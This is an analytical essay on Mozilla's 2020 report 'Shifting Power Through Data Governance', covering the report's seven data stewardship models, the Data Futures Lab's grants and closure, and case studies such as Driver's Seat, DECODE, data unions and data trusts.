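# Mozilla's "Shifting Power Through Data Governance" report and its seven models of data stewardship

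## How the report was made and what Mozilla used it for

*Shifting Power Through Data Governance* (2020) is a 22-page report on alternatives to letting companies manage the data they collect. It describes seven, including data cooperatives and data marketplaces. Two outside researchers, Jonathan van Geuns and Ana Brandusescu, wrote it with Mozilla Insights, a research team at the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit parent of the company that makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla wanted the research as groundwork for the Data Futures Lab ("the Lab"), a new programme of grants and meetings.

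The PDF is dated September 2020, and the web version by van Geuns and Brandusescu is dated 16 September. One page in Mozilla's online library gives May instead, but that cannot be the date of the finished text, because "Shifting Power Through Data Governance" mentions a privacy app's fundraising in June and its customer numbers in August.

### The problem and the vocabulary

Van Geuns and Brandusescu start with how large platforms make money. A company like Facebook offers a free service, uses it to gather data about nearly everything people do, and sells advertising against that data. They ask who could compete with a company that already has so much of the market, and how the people behind the data could gain some power over it. This first statement of the problem barely mentions consent. Six months later, Mozilla's glossary for the Lab, *What do we mean by the terms we use?*, describes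 technology companies as extracting vast amounts of data "via broken models of consent". Roughly, this means that a user agrees once, and the company makes every later decision and keeps most of the value.

Data governance means the rules by which whoever holds data, government or not, decides how it is used. Van Geuns and Brandusescu treat it as a process for making decisions and exercising power. Data stewardship is the narrower practice of managing data, or the rights over it, on behalf of other people and toward some societal goal. The data subject is the person the data describes, such as a driver whose trips an app records. The data holder is the company, agency or other body that has the data and controls access to it.

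A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in another party's interest rather than one's own. In many countries, doctors owe this duty to their patients and lawyers owe it to their clients. "Shifting Power Through Data Governance" gives Facebook as a counter-example, because the company puts its shareholders' interests above those of the people whose data it collects.

Mozilla's umbrella term for everything that departs from the platform model is "alternative data governance". Mozilla Insights counted an arrangement under this heading if it seeks to empower people in at least one of three ways:

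- it shifts agency from data collectors to data subjects and beneficiaries;
- it shares the benefits of data among several parties;
- it manages data so as to represent several interests.

A scheme has to meet only one criterion, so the test is fairly loose. A scheme can pass by sharing revenue even if the data holder still makes all the decisions.

### Seven models from 250 texts

The method was a literature review. Mozilla Insights and the two researchers assembled a catalogue of more than 250 texts on data stewardship and alternative governance, picked out the approaches that came up most often, and wrote a short definition of each with examples. Six of the seven models earned their place by frequency. The seventh, the data marketplace, is an "honorable mention", which the authors justify only by remarking that each approach illustrates something interesting about data governance. In brief,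 the seven are:

- **Data cooperative:** people or organisations pool their data for the group's benefit, often in a body that they own together and control democratically.
- **Data commons:** a community pools data and shares it as a common resource, as Wikipedia's contributors do.
- **Data collaborative:** companies make their private data available to inform research or public decisions.
- **Data trust:** a trustee looks after data rights in the sole interest of the beneficiaries.
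- **Data fiduciary:** an intermediary, which may be a professional under a duty of care or only a piece of software, sits between individuals and the companies that collect data.
- **Indigenous data sovereignty:** Indigenous Peoples take control of data about their people, territories and knowledge from governments and other institutions.
- **Data marketplace:** consumers sell or trade their personal data for services or other benefits.

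Van Geuns and Brandusescu offer this list as a general overview and say that it is neither a detailed map of the field nor a legal analysis. The models overlap, and one project can combine several of them. The descriptions come from theory, so working organisations may not fit them neatly.

"Shifting Power Through Data Governance" was meant to draw categories from the literature that Mozilla could use to sort real initiatives around the world, but the definitions were too fluid. This seems a predictable result of the method, because counting how often scholars discuss a model measures scholarly interest, and scholars can write a great deal about a model before anyone has built one. The literature was also largely in English and concentrated on a handful of countries. The report acknowledges this, and found little sign that the theories had much currency beyond parts of Europe, Canada and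 the United States.

### The companion studies

The report was part of a series that Mozilla Insights' *About This Research* describes as exploring literature, defining approaches, mapping initiatives, considering risks and looking for ways to support the field. Van Geuns and Brandusescu did the first two of these jobs, and other people did the rest.

Stefan Baack and Madeleine Maxwell did the mapping. Their landscape scan, also from September 2020, classified 110 initiatives from 37 countries to find out who was trying these models and where. Regional researchers in Africa, Latin America, South East Asia, and Central and Eastern Europe helped with the scan.

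Mozilla Insights commissioned "What Could Go Wrong?" from Keith Porcaro as a "red team" brief, intended to attack the plan. Porcaro drafted it in isolation from the other research, using invented stories of future projects that fail through inertia, exclusion or capture by entrenched interests. The brief does not represent Mozilla's position, and because the stories are fictional, they are not evidence of how often stewardship projects fail.

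The last study, "What Helps?", came out in March 2021. Katya Abazajian wrote it, with Bex Hong Hurwitz as a lead contributor. The earlier work had relied mostly on documents, but Abazajian's team interviewed people at more than 20 organisations between November 2020 and January 2021. Some of these were "builders", who make the technology or run the initiative, others were "supporting entities", which fund, advise or convene builders, and many were both. The team also ran short follow-up surveys and compiled a library of 114 supporting entities.

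Of the 21 organisations that Mozilla Insights lists as participants, 16 were based in North America or Europe, two were global, and only three were in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Abazajian acknowledges this tilt. Another weakness is that the study's material on public demand came mainly from builders, who have an obvious interest in that demand existing. Even so, the builders were not especially optimistic. The interviews suggested that talk of specific governance models might not resonate with the general public, and that groups such as trade unions and credit unions were better prospects because they already know how to govern themselves and lack only the technology.

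Mozilla condensed the advice to the Lab into three points:

- support rules and practices for safe experimentation with data, to limit the risk of harm;
- fund "shared infrastructure", such as data schemas, open privacy tools and legal templates that many projects can reuse;
- keep Indigenous-owned and local initiatives in focus.

The full study also recommended that the Lab connect builders across regions and help them document what they learn, because they rarely have time to do that while running a project.

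### How the research fed the Lab

Mozilla had already decided to create the Data Futures Lab when the first report came out, and announced it in the preface. The research could therefore shape the Lab's work but was not the reason for creating it. Mozilla officially launched the Lab in March 2021, at a session that Mozilla Festival's *Mozilla Data Futures Lab Launch* (2021) advertised as a place to explore what data stewardship is. Siegel Family Endowment, Luminate and Mozilla itself funded the Lab, according to Mozilla's *Data Futures Lab* page.

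Some of the report's influence is easy to trace. The Lab's glossary lists the same seven models, in the same order, as its examples of alternative data governance. Three of the experts van Geuns and Brandusescu thank for their contributions, Sylvie Delacroix, Anouk Ruhaak and Richard Whitt, became Mozilla fellows supporting the Lab's grantees in 2021. Driver's Seat, a cooperative of gig drivers and the report's example of a data cooperative, then took part in the "What Helps?" interviews and won a grant in 2022.

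The first grants, though, were made too early to reflect Abazajian's advice. A founder of Signalboost, an encrypted messaging service for activists, announced a $100,000 award in *Signalboost is now part of Mozilla's DataFutures Lab* (2021), posted on 1 February, a month before "What Helps?" appeared.

### What the Lab funded

Mozilla lists 20 grants in two strands. Cohort grants went to groups of projects that the Lab mentored together, while infrastructure grants paid for tools, standards and methods for others to reuse.

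| Year | Cohort grants | Infrastructure grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Signalboost (encrypted broadcasts and hotlines); Consumer Reports (an app for making data requests to companies); Worker Info Exchange (gig workers' access to their own data) | Consumer Reports (a technical standard for data requests) |
| 2022 | Driver's Seat Cooperative (drivers' pooled work data); Drivers Coop (a driver-owned ride service); PLACE (urban mapping images in a legal trust); Digital Democracy (an offline app for recording rights abuses) | Te Hiku Media (documentation for an Indigenous data licence) |
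| 2023 | DataKind (broadband gaps in the US); OONI (tests of website blocking); Posmo (a market for mobility data); Tattle (a browser plugin against online gender-based violence); Tidepool (donated data from diabetes devices) | Data Nutrition Project (a convening on dataset auditing) |
| 2024 | None | Data Provenance Initiative (origins and licences of AI training datasets); University of Pretoria's Data Science Law Lab (a new data licence); FLAIR (speech recognition for an Indigenous language); Imperial College London (privacy risks in synthetic data); Fundación Vía Libre (a dataset of stereotypes in Argentina) |

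The programme was small, with grants totalling $1.5 million between 2021 and 2024 and averaging $75,000 each, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Building a Human-Centric Data Economy* (2024). Mozilla's *Four organizations rethinking our data economy* announced four awards of up to $100,000 each in 2022, and Cartró Sabaté (2022) reported in *Digital Democracy named a member of the 2022 Mozilla Data Futures Lab* that Digital Democracy received the full amount. A year later, Mozilla chose five projects from 105 applicants, with the same maximum award, according to its *We're supporting five new projects building crowdsourced datasets for the public good* (2023). The call for that round had set aside $400,000, so unless that sum grew, not all five can have received the maximum.

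In the 2024 infrastructure round, the limit was $50,000 per award. More than 250 applicants from 54 countries competed for five awards, according to Mozilla's *The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees* (2024). Together, these limits and Signalboost's award come to at most $1.25 million for 15 grants, which leaves roughly $250,000 or more for the other five.

The grants followed the advice on shared infrastructure most closely. Eight of the 20 were explicitly for shared infrastructure, and some closely fit Abazajian's examples. Consumer Reports' standard for data requests is open technical infrastructure, and the Pretoria licence is more or less a legal template. Most of the money still went to individual projects, because the cohort grants were larger and more numerous.

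The Lab did less for Indigenous-owned and local groups. Te Hiku Media, a small Māori radio station in New Zealand, is the clearest example, and FLAIR's project is for an Indigenous language community. But all four members of the 2022 cohort, the first chosen after "What Helps?", had their offices in the United States. Over the four years, only four grants went to organisations in Asia, Africa, Latin America or the Pacific: Tattle, Te Hiku Media, the Pretoria lab and Fundación Vía Libre. The Lab also gave groups from Kenya, Uganda, Ghana, South Africa and Brazil a platform at its showcases, though this was presumably worth less to them than a grant.

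None of the 20 grants had the stated purpose of producing general rules for safe experimentation. The closest work was the Data Nutrition Project's meeting on good practice in auditing datasets and the ethics criteria for data intermediaries that Posmo, a Swiss cooperative, published with the Lab's guidance. The Lab did better on the recommendations about connection and learning. It held 19 community calls, and several grantees told Siegel Family Endowment that contact with other projects was among the most useful parts of the programme.

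Drivers Coop, Driver's Seat, Posmo, PLACE and Te Hiku Media all recognisably fit among the seven models. Signalboost does not, and nor do most of the 2024 grants, which deal with problems in AI datasets such as missing documentation and bias. Other projects took up governance only after other work. Mozilla's *A Data Futures Lab update* says that by June 2021 Worker Info Exchange had won two Dutch court cases, one of which confirmed its right to request data from ride-hailing companies on drivers' behalf. It began discussing who should decide how to use that data collectively only after those rulings. The order makes sense, since drivers cannot govern data that Uber has not handed over, but it means the Lab's grants tested the models less directly than one might expect.

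Erik Forman, co-founder of Drivers Coop, found that drivers worried less about owning their data than about income and steady work. Most did not at first see what these concerns had to do with data.

### How the Lab ended

By November 2024 the Lab had "ceased as a standalone initiative", according to a case study by Siegel Family Endowment and the Lab. The case study gives no reason and presents the ending as a kind of success, with the wider foundation taking over the Lab's approach to funding and support. It is a friendly account, since the Lab helped produce it and Siegel was one of the Lab's funders.

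In the same month, the Mozilla Foundation cut about 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy and global programmes divisions, according to Silicon Republic's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*. J. Bob Alotta, the head of global programmes, had been on the project team for the 2020 report and spoke at the Lab's launch. Neither Siegel nor Silicon Republic connects the cuts to the Lab's closure, and the Lab may have closed first.

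The foundation then put new grantmaking "on hold" while it worked out a strategy, according to Mozilla's *What We Fund*. Mozilla's *Funding the future of trustworthy tech* called 2025 a year of experimentation and said the foundation wanted to fund projects for longer, from prototype to sustainability. The Lab's grants, by contrast, had mostly paid for a prototype or a single piece of work.

### Mozilla and data governance in 2026

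Mozilla's main work on data governance is now the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities and organisations share datasets for AI on terms they set. It launched on 6 November 2025. *State of Mozilla 2025* (Mozilla, 2025) lists growing the platform as a focus for the foundation's programmes in the year ahead. The Data Collective has its own board and a chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, who previously directed Common Voice, Mozilla's project for collecting donated speech recordings.

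Common Voice releases its recordings for anyone to use without conditions. Gillin (2026) recounts in *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* that, as generative AI spread, some contributing communities began to ask who profited from that openness. Communities that want other terms can use the Data Collective, where they can require attribution, allow only research or educational use, restrict access to certain regions, or ask for payment. Common Voice continues unchanged, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*.

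For paid datasets, Mozilla plans to let the uploader set the price and keep the whole licence fee, while the downloader pays the platform a further 5%. Enforcement is the weak point. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) observed that special licence terms are harder to enforce than to write. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* make the licence a direct agreement between the supplier and the user of the data, with the platform as go-between. This seems to leave a small community to pursue a large company on its own if the company breaks the terms.

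Mozilla traces the Data Collective to Common Voice rather than to the 2020 report. The launch announcement (Mozilla, 2025) calls it an evolution of that project, and Gillin gives the same account. The platform does resemble one model in the report, though perhaps not the one van Geuns and Brandusescu would have chosen. Its terms of service describe it as a "marketplace", the model they added as an honorable mention. They had in mind consumers selling their own personal data, and in their answers to common questions they stressed that the project was not about selling personal data. The Data Collective, by contrast, deals in whole datasets, and a supplier can refuse payment altogether.

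## Models that pool or trade data: cooperatives, commons, collaboratives and marketplaces

The models that pool or trade data differ mainly in who decides what happens to it. Van Geuns and Brandusescu give each model about a page, and those pages show roughly the following main differences.

| Model | Who decides | Who benefits | How power is meant to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | The members, usually with one vote each | The members, through services or a share of profits | Members own the body that holds the data, so no outside owner sets its aims |
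| Commons | The community that contributes and maintains the data | Anyone the rules admit, which can be everyone | Shared access ends a company's or state's exclusive hold |
| Collaborative | The companies that hold the data, with their partners | Researchers, public agencies and, indirectly, the public | Public bodies see what only companies could see before |
| Marketplace | Each seller, within the platform's terms | Sellers, buyers and the platform | People can charge for their data or refuse to sell |

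Cooperatives and commons give people a say as a group. A collaborative moves power from companies towards governments and researchers, which may or may not help the people the data is about. In a marketplace, each person can turn down a sale but has little influence over anything else.

### Cooperatives

Van Geuns and Brandusescu call a data cooperative a legal construct that its members "often" own and control. Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025), in *Data Cooperatives*, define it more strictly. Members must own the cooperative, decide together how to use the data, and share the benefits fairly, while each keeps ownership of their own data. The cooperative must also follow and promote the seven traditional cooperative principles, which include voluntary membership, democratic control and autonomy.

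The report's main example is Driver's Seat, a cooperative founded in the United States in 2019 for ride-hail and delivery drivers. Companies like Uber know where the customers are and what every trip pays, but drivers see only part of this information. In Mozilla's *Gig workers find solidarity through data*, Hays Witt, the cooperative's chief executive, complained that the companies design their alerts and bonus offers to send drivers where the companies want them, and that drivers can hardly tell whether an offer is a good deal.

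Driver's Seat planned to give drivers better information and to sell some of it to cities. Orchi, in *Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands*, describes the drivers' side for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the cooperative. The DRK Foundation, another funder, describes the sales. The scheme worked like this:

1. A driver installs a free app, which explains how the cooperative uses data, and lets it connect to their accounts with Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and so on.
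2. At the start of a shift, the driver checks which company is paying best nearby. The app then logs hours, miles and pay automatically.
3. At the end of the day, the driver sees what they earned and how it compares with other drivers' earnings.
4. The cooperative combines the drivers' records and sells data to local and state governments, which want it for planning, making policy and enforcing rules.
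5. If the cooperative makes a profit, its members share it.

Drivers who used the app could choose to join the cooperative, and members could receive a share of profits and serve on its elected board.

There is some evidence that the first three steps worked. Orchi reports that the app grew from 2,000 to more than 5,000 users between September 2021 and December 2022, and that drivers reported an average 13% rise in income. The income figure comes from a funder and is based on drivers' own reports, with no mention of a comparison group. The benefit might also shrink as the app spreads, because a tip about the best place to work is less useful when every driver has it.

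The evidence on sales is weaker. Futurism's *Thousands of New York Drivers Create Worker-Owned Version of Uber* repeated a New York Times report that the cooperative had started selling traffic data to city governments, but named no buyer or price. Witt also contributed to a survey of ride-hail and delivery workers for a San Francisco public body, published as *On-demand and on-the-edge* (Benner, Johansson and colleagues, 2020), but this seems to have been commissioned research rather than a sale of data from the app. No public record has turned up of Driver's Seat paying a dividend.

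Selling trip data could also harm people outside the cooperative. In the opening chapter of the red-team brief, Mozilla's *Part I*, Porcaro imagines a city that buys ride data from a driver-owned cooperative and then mistakenly releases individual trips when answering a freedom-of-information request. The release leads to stalking and domestic violence, and the city ends the programme. The victims would presumably include passengers, who have no vote in a drivers' cooperative.

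By March 2024, the Platform Co-op Directory described Driver's Seat as in a phase of "reflection and introspection" and listed its challenges as finding funding and competing for market share. The entry lists only ten members, but that figure may be wrong, since the entry also gives the cooperative's age as eight years, which cannot be right.

The app continued after the cooperative ended. By September 2024 it had moved to the Worker's Algorithm Observatory, a research group based at Princeton University, according to *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (2024). In the app's store listing, *WAO Driver's Seat*, the Observatory tells former cooperative users to create new accounts, promises that the app will always be free and invites drivers to contribute to research, but does not mention ownership, votes or profits. A Princeton thesis, *Designing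 for Efficiency* (2025), found that the app had lacked regular updates and no longer fully met drivers' needs. The Observatory's own website features a different tool and does not mention Driver's Seat. No public explanation of when or why the cooperative ended has turned up.

Money is a plausible reason. Cooperatives told Mozilla Insights that they needed a different kind of investment from most start-ups, because venture capitalists usually want a company that grows fast and a chance to sell their stake. Driver's Seat had backing from Start.coop, which was experimenting with funding suited to cooperatives, but Driver's Seat also needed cities to keep buying from it.

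Savvy Cooperative, the other main example, instead sells companies and researchers access to patients through its platform. Patients earn money by taking part in interviews, surveys, focus groups and product tests, and they need not join the cooperative to do this, MedCity News reported. Under Savvy Cooperative's *Class A Public Membership Agreement Summary*, those who do join buy one share and can earn "patronage dividends" that depend on how much they participate. The fee was $34, and Savvy waived it for patients who could not afford it, according to GEO's *Co-op lets patients monetize their own health data*. Members also vote, according to Savvy's profile on identity.coop.

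Savvy looks more like a patient-owned market-research panel than a pool of data. This may be an advantage, because a drug company that wants to know what living with a disease is like has to ask someone who has it, whereas Uber has a driver's trip records whether or not the driver joins a cooperative. It is unclear whether Savvy was still operating in 2026. An undated AcademyHealth biography of its founder, Jen Horonjeff, describes it in the present tense.

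Researchers remain interested in data cooperatives. *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of data governance by disability communities, presents them as giving communities more direct control over later uses of their data than trusts do. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on a 2019 proposal by Hardjono and Pentland for a cooperative modelled on a credit union, which would gather members' personal data, analyse it for them and return the value to them. In theory, such a cooperative is strong on both collective decision-making and benefit sharing.

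Working cooperatives have had a harder time. Mendonça and colleagues name coordination, growth and keeping members engaged as the main challenges. For *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, Tortorici (2026) studied the Drivers Cooperative, the New York ride service that the Lab funded as Drivers Coop, through 16 interviews and six months of participant observation. The cooperative's efforts to grow eventually separated members from the platform they were supposed to own. It is more a ride service than a data project, but a data cooperative that needs many members to make its data worth buying could face the same strain.

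### Commons

A data commons is a shared pool of data that usually serves some public good. Van Geuns and Brandusescu consider it the model with the most working examples, including Wikipedia, Wikidata and OpenStreetMap. Individuals have less control over the data they contribute than they would in a cooperative, which is fine for a map of footpaths but much less so for medical records.

Openness alone does not make a commons fair or durable, so many writers turn to the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who set out eight principles in 1990 for communities that manage shared resources. Several of them carry over to data fairly directly:

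- **Clear boundaries:** people know who may use the data and for what, for instance through a licence.
- **Fair exchange:** what people get out bears some relation to what they put in.
- **Collective choice:** people who live under the rules can help change them.
- **Monitoring and penalties:** someone checks how people use the resource, and penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence.
- **Conflict resolution:** members have a quick and accessible way to settle disputes.

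*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* associates data cooperatives with fair exchange and collective choice because the members who supply the data also share the surplus and can vote to change the rules. Fair exchange is harder to achieve in an open commons, where a company can use all the data without contributing anything.

Ostrom studied resources like fisheries and pastures, where the danger is that people take too much. Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, so the danger is more that a stranger will use it against the people who made it, and monitoring strangers costs money. Porcaro illustrates this with a story about a consortium that builds an open collection of speech in African languages, with rules on acceptable use. When the money runs out, nobody is left to enforce the rules, and a European company uses the recordings to build voice surveillance tools for governments.

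A commons does not necessarily take anything away from large companies. Mendonça and colleagues describe a commons for environmental data from a US government agency, whose partners include Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It gives access to researchers and the public, but also to companies that were already powerful.

The main example in "Shifting Power Through Data Governance" is DECODE, a consortium of 15 European partners that included the cities of Barcelona and Amsterdam. It wanted residents to be able to share data for local needs without giving up their privacy, and used tools such as distributed ledgers, which are records that many computers keep jointly. Between 2017 and 2019 it launched four pilots:

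- one on participatory politics;
- one on environmental data;
- one on verifying age or identity;
- a login system for neighbourhood networks, so that residents could bypass Facebook.

Environmental readings that residents collect and share are a clear case of a commons. The identity and login pilots fit less well, since their main use is to let one person access a service without handing over more data than necessary. They may have made people more willing to share data, but they pooled little themselves. Van Geuns and Brandusescu give no results for any of the pilots, so in their report DECODE illustrates what a city could try but doesn't show that it works.

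DECODE's partners saw city governments as "custodians of digital rights". This gives a public authority a role that Wikipedia's volunteers fill themselves, and a resident who distrusts the city might see it as just another data holder.

### Collaboratives

The partners in a data collaborative can keep a company's data among themselves, let an independent third party control access to it, or publish it. For example, a city might use ride-hail companies' trip data to plan its streets. Driver's Seat offered cities a way to get similar data from drivers, without the companies' cooperation.

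The weakness of a data collaborative is that it depends on the company's consent. GovLab, a research group that has catalogued about 200 collaboratives, lists six reasons why a company might take part: reciprocity, revenue, research, regulatory compliance, reputation and responsibility. Apart from compliance, a company can stop finding any of these persuasive. The people whose data is shared usually have no say in the decision. A passenger who gave Uber a destination did not agree to its use in urban planning, and Uber's data also leaves out people who took the bus. Even supporters of collaboratives accept that reusing company data raises problems of consent and bias.

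The report's main example, Global Forest Watch, avoids most of these problems because its data is about forests. The World Resources Institute convenes the partnership of dozens of companies, organisations and research institutes, which combine forest datasets with satellite images to show deforestation on a public map. Since 2014, the platform has helped thousands of people monitor forests and act against illegal clearing and fires. In 2019 it added a service for businesses concerned about deforestation in their supply chains.

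This does seem to shift some power, since someone who is clearing a forest illegally can no longer count on going unnoticed. But we can learn little from it about the harder case, in which a company has to release information it would rather keep. Van Geuns and Brandusescu do not identify which of the platform's data was originally private.

### Marketplaces and the price of privacy

Streamr at least partly fits the idea of a marketplace where consumers sell their own data. Businesses and individuals could use it to bundle and sell real-time data, with a promise of earning revenue ethically. It seems to have appealed mostly to specialists. Unpublished market research by Streamr and Swash, cited by Mozilla Insights, found that early adopters of their data union tools often already had strong technical skills and did not need a polished product.

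The other example, oneTRANSPORT in the UK, hardly fits the model, because its sellers were public and private organisations with transport data rather than consumers. Its users included local governments and transport authorities. Data holders kept control of their own datasets and got analytics tools as an incentive to take part. oneTRANSPORT was closer to a collaborative that charges, and it gave no additional power to travellers whose journeys ended up in the datasets.

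Critics object on principle to marketplaces where consumers sell their personal data. They argue that these markets reward collection that perhaps should not happen at all, and make selling personal data seem normal as long as the people it describes get a share of the money. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that "data dividends" would hurt consumers and benefit companies by making privacy a commodity rather than a right. Privacy International argued that payment cannot replace data rights. Mozilla Insights worried that people seeking individual payments will be less interested in bargaining together.

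The argument for payment is that companies already collect people's data and make money from it. If that is going to continue, it is not obvious why the people who supply the data should be the only ones who get nothing. Horonjeff told MedCity News that patients had been giving companies their insights for free while their own medical bills piled up. In a 2018 survey by the Insights Network, 79% of Americans said they wanted compensation when their data is shared, though people who want this may still prefer that their data not be shared at all.

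Paying people for their data seems easiest to defend in a case like Savvy's, where patients spend time answering questions and know what they are telling the company. It is harder to defend for continuous tracking, where people selling their data cannot know what a buyer will infer from it. People who most need the money are also the most likely to accept a small payment.

### Data unions and the trouble with bargaining

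One person's data is worth little to a platform, so that person has almost no bargaining power. According to *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), companies acquire valuable data through billions of exchanges that each seem trivial to the individual. The paper proposes that many separate groups with lasting market power negotiate over the use of information in AI products.

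A data union pools its members' data or data rights and negotiates with a company for money, stronger privacy or the ability to take data elsewhere. Van Geuns and Brandusescu discuss it under marketplaces and compare it to a credit union. Mendonça and colleagues distinguish it from a cooperative because a union negotiates with outsiders, while a cooperative mainly governs how its members' data is used. One organisation could do both.

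Porcaro doubts that data unions would work at scale. A union needs a critical mass of members before a platform will take it seriously, but people have little reason to join until it has won something. The platform may also leave, as Google News had done in Spain and Uber and Lyft had threatened to do in California. Those companies were reacting to laws rather than to data unions, but a company willing to leave over a law is unlikely to yield to pressure from a group of its users.

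Members can also make their own deals. Porcaro gives the example of Xander, who has type 2 diabetes and belongs to a data union. His health insurer refuses to negotiate with the union but offers him lower premiums in return for data from his fitness tracker and medical devices. He needs the insurance, so he accepts and leaves the union.

Trade unions face versions of all these problems, but in many countries the law helps them. An American employer must bargain with a recognised union, but nothing in the story obliges Xander's insurer to talk to anyone. Some of the people Mozilla Insights interviewed shared this view and were pessimistic about large-scale bargaining over data unless the law changed.

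Porcaro allows that a union may succeed on a small scale if it has leverage and deals with only a few platforms. Leverage could come from a monopoly over a source of data or over a community of users. Ride-hail drivers meet the second condition, because a few companies dominate their work. But those companies record every trip themselves, so drivers cannot withhold the data unless they stop driving. Patients with a rare disease might have more leverage, since a company that needs their data may have no other source.

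Later work on AI is not much more encouraging. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even publishers may have little bargaining power if AI companies can do without licences. Better ways to measure each contribution's value would make negotiations easier but would not remove the imbalance. The paper still favours collective action, alongside antitrust enforcement, and predicts that it will be as hard to organise as labour rights were.

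Pooled data can also be useful without any bargaining. FairFare, the tool that the Worker's Algorithm Observatory features on its website, collects pay records from drivers who agree to share them. Researchers built it with Colorado Independent Drivers United, a drivers' union, according to Princeton University's *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*. The tool estimates the company's share of fares by comparing what riders paid with what drivers received. *FairFare* (2025) reports that organisers who helped shape the tool said drivers would benefit mainly from pooling data for policy advocacy, and less from using it to make better individual decisions. Driver's Seat, by contrast, presented its app to drivers mainly as a way to make better individual decisions.

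Porcaro warns about this approach too, in a story about a trade union that spends so much on a monitoring app that it neglects ordinary organising, and then leaves most of the data unused. FairFare's designers reduced that risk by automating data collection, which organisers had previously done by asking drivers for screenshots, and by starting with a figure that the organisers wanted to show lawmakers.

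Colorado's SB24-075 now requires ride-hail companies to show a driver what the rider paid as soon as a trip ends and, before the rider tips, to show the rider what the driver will receive, according to CITP's *Revolutionizing Rideshare*. Drivers get this information whether or not they have joined a union or shared any data, so a company cannot avoid the rule through a side deal with a driver like Xander.

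## Models that rest on a duty or a right to govern: trusts, fiduciaries and Indigenous data sovereignty

A law like Colorado's gives every driver the same right, but a right is little use to people who never exercise it. Advocates of data trusts think few people have the time or knowledge to exercise their rights over data, so they want a trustee to do it for them.

### How a data trust is meant to work

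In an ordinary trust, a trustee manages property, such as a house or some savings, for the benefit of someone else. The trustee has a fiduciary duty to that person, the beneficiary. A data trust applies this arrangement to data. The proposal by Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, works roughly like this:

1. People choose a trust whose terms suit them. One trust might share health data with medical researchers but never with advertisers.
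2. They place their legal rights over their data in the trust. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, these include rights to move data elsewhere and to have a company erase it.
3. The trustees exercise those rights for all the beneficiaries together, with a duty of undivided loyalty to them.
4. A company that wants the data has to negotiate with the trustees, who follow the trust's terms.
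5. Anyone who is unhappy with the trust can switch to another.

Delacroix and Lawrence prefer data trusts to giving people ownership of their data. They compare personal data to a river. People whose land borders it have some rights to the water, but so do their neighbours upstream and downstream. Ownership would also leave each person to monitor dozens of companies, which trustees could do as a job.

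Van Geuns and Brandusescu leave several questions about data trusts open, including fairly basic legal ones. Trust law exists only in some countries, including the UK, the US and Canada. Other legal systems often have some kind of fiduciary duty, such as that of a person who manages a dead person's estate, but it is unclear which of these duties would suit data.

Lawyers also disagree about what a trust can hold. Hardinges, in *Data trusts in 2020*, reports legal advice that data itself cannot be the property of a trust under existing law. Ben McFarlane, a law professor, argued in 2019 that people's rights over data could be held in trust, and Delacroix and Lawrence agree. But people would have to transfer those rights to a trustee, and according to *Terms of Care*, nobody can currently do that with the GDPR's rights of portability and erasure. If that is right, a trust could not hold two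 of the most useful rights, though a trustee could perhaps act as each person's agent instead, much as Worker Info Exchange did for ride-hail drivers.

Someone also has to check on the trustees. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take a dishonest trustee to court, but a trust with a million beneficiaries would probably need regular audits as well. As of 2020, nobody had worked out how to do these audits. Van Geuns and Brandusescu also ask whether a company that collects data could ever be a reliable trustee.

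### Three early examples

Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, proposed an "urban data trust" for data from Quayside, its planned development in Toronto. Pedestrians cannot click "agree" before walking past a sensor, and Hardinges suggests that a trust might let residents give "community consent" where asking each person is not feasible. But in Toronto, the company that wanted to build the district was also proposing the body that would govern its data. Ontario's privacy commissioner called the trust "problematic" in September 2019, according to a Toronto Star story that van Geuns and Brandusescu cite. The plan had ended by the time their report came out.

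One of Sidewalk's proposals inspired a story in Mozilla's *Part III*, the last chapter of Porcaro's red-team brief. A technology company sponsors a data trust for a smart city, and the trust's rules make all the sensor data public, so competitors can use it too. But the rules do not require software built from the data to be open. The sponsor, which is best placed to build such software, develops a proprietary product and sells it back to the city. Nobody in the story breaks a rule, so a loyal trustee who only applied the rules would not have prevented this outcome.

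The Open Data Institute, or ODI, a British nonprofit, ran three pilots with UK government funding between December 2018 and March 2019:

- **Illegal wildlife trade:** the ODI worked with WILDLABS, a conservation technology network, on sharing video and audio from the wild. Academics had collected data for research, while developers wanted it for tools against trafficking.
- **Food waste:** with WRAP, a not-for-profit organisation, it studied how companies in a supply chain could share data on what they throw away.
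- **Greenwich:** with the London borough and the Greater London Authority, it looked at data on parking spaces, charging points for electric cars and energy use in social housing.

None of these pilots seems to have produced a working trust. WILDLABS was still looking for money to set one up, and the Greenwich work led to recommendations on how to design one. The ODI found "huge demand" from organisations to explore the idea, and concluded that trusts could help where the parties' interests conflict. Hardinges, who worked at the ODI, later conceded that much of the demand had been "top down" and called for research into whether citizens wanted data trusts at all.

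The ODI says its data trusts "are not legal trusts" either. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that advised on two of the pilots, the ODI found UK trust law "inappropriate" for the purpose. It believes other legal forms can impose the same independence and duties. The pilots also began with organisations that already had data, while Delacroix and Lawrence begin with the people the data describes. A tenant in Greenwich might have benefited from better use of heating data without having any part in the decision to share it.

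OpenCorporates, the report's main example, publishes legal and financial information about companies and sells expanded access to subscribers. A trust oversees the business to keep it to its mission of corporate transparency, but nobody has given the trust their personal data rights to exercise. Van Geuns and Brandusescu admit that OpenCorporates does not neatly fit their definition and say they included it "for lack of many others".

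The figure of "more than 1.8 million companies" for the OpenCorporates database is almost certainly wrong. Britain alone had over four million registered companies in 2020, and the database covers many countries. The intended number was probably about 180 million.

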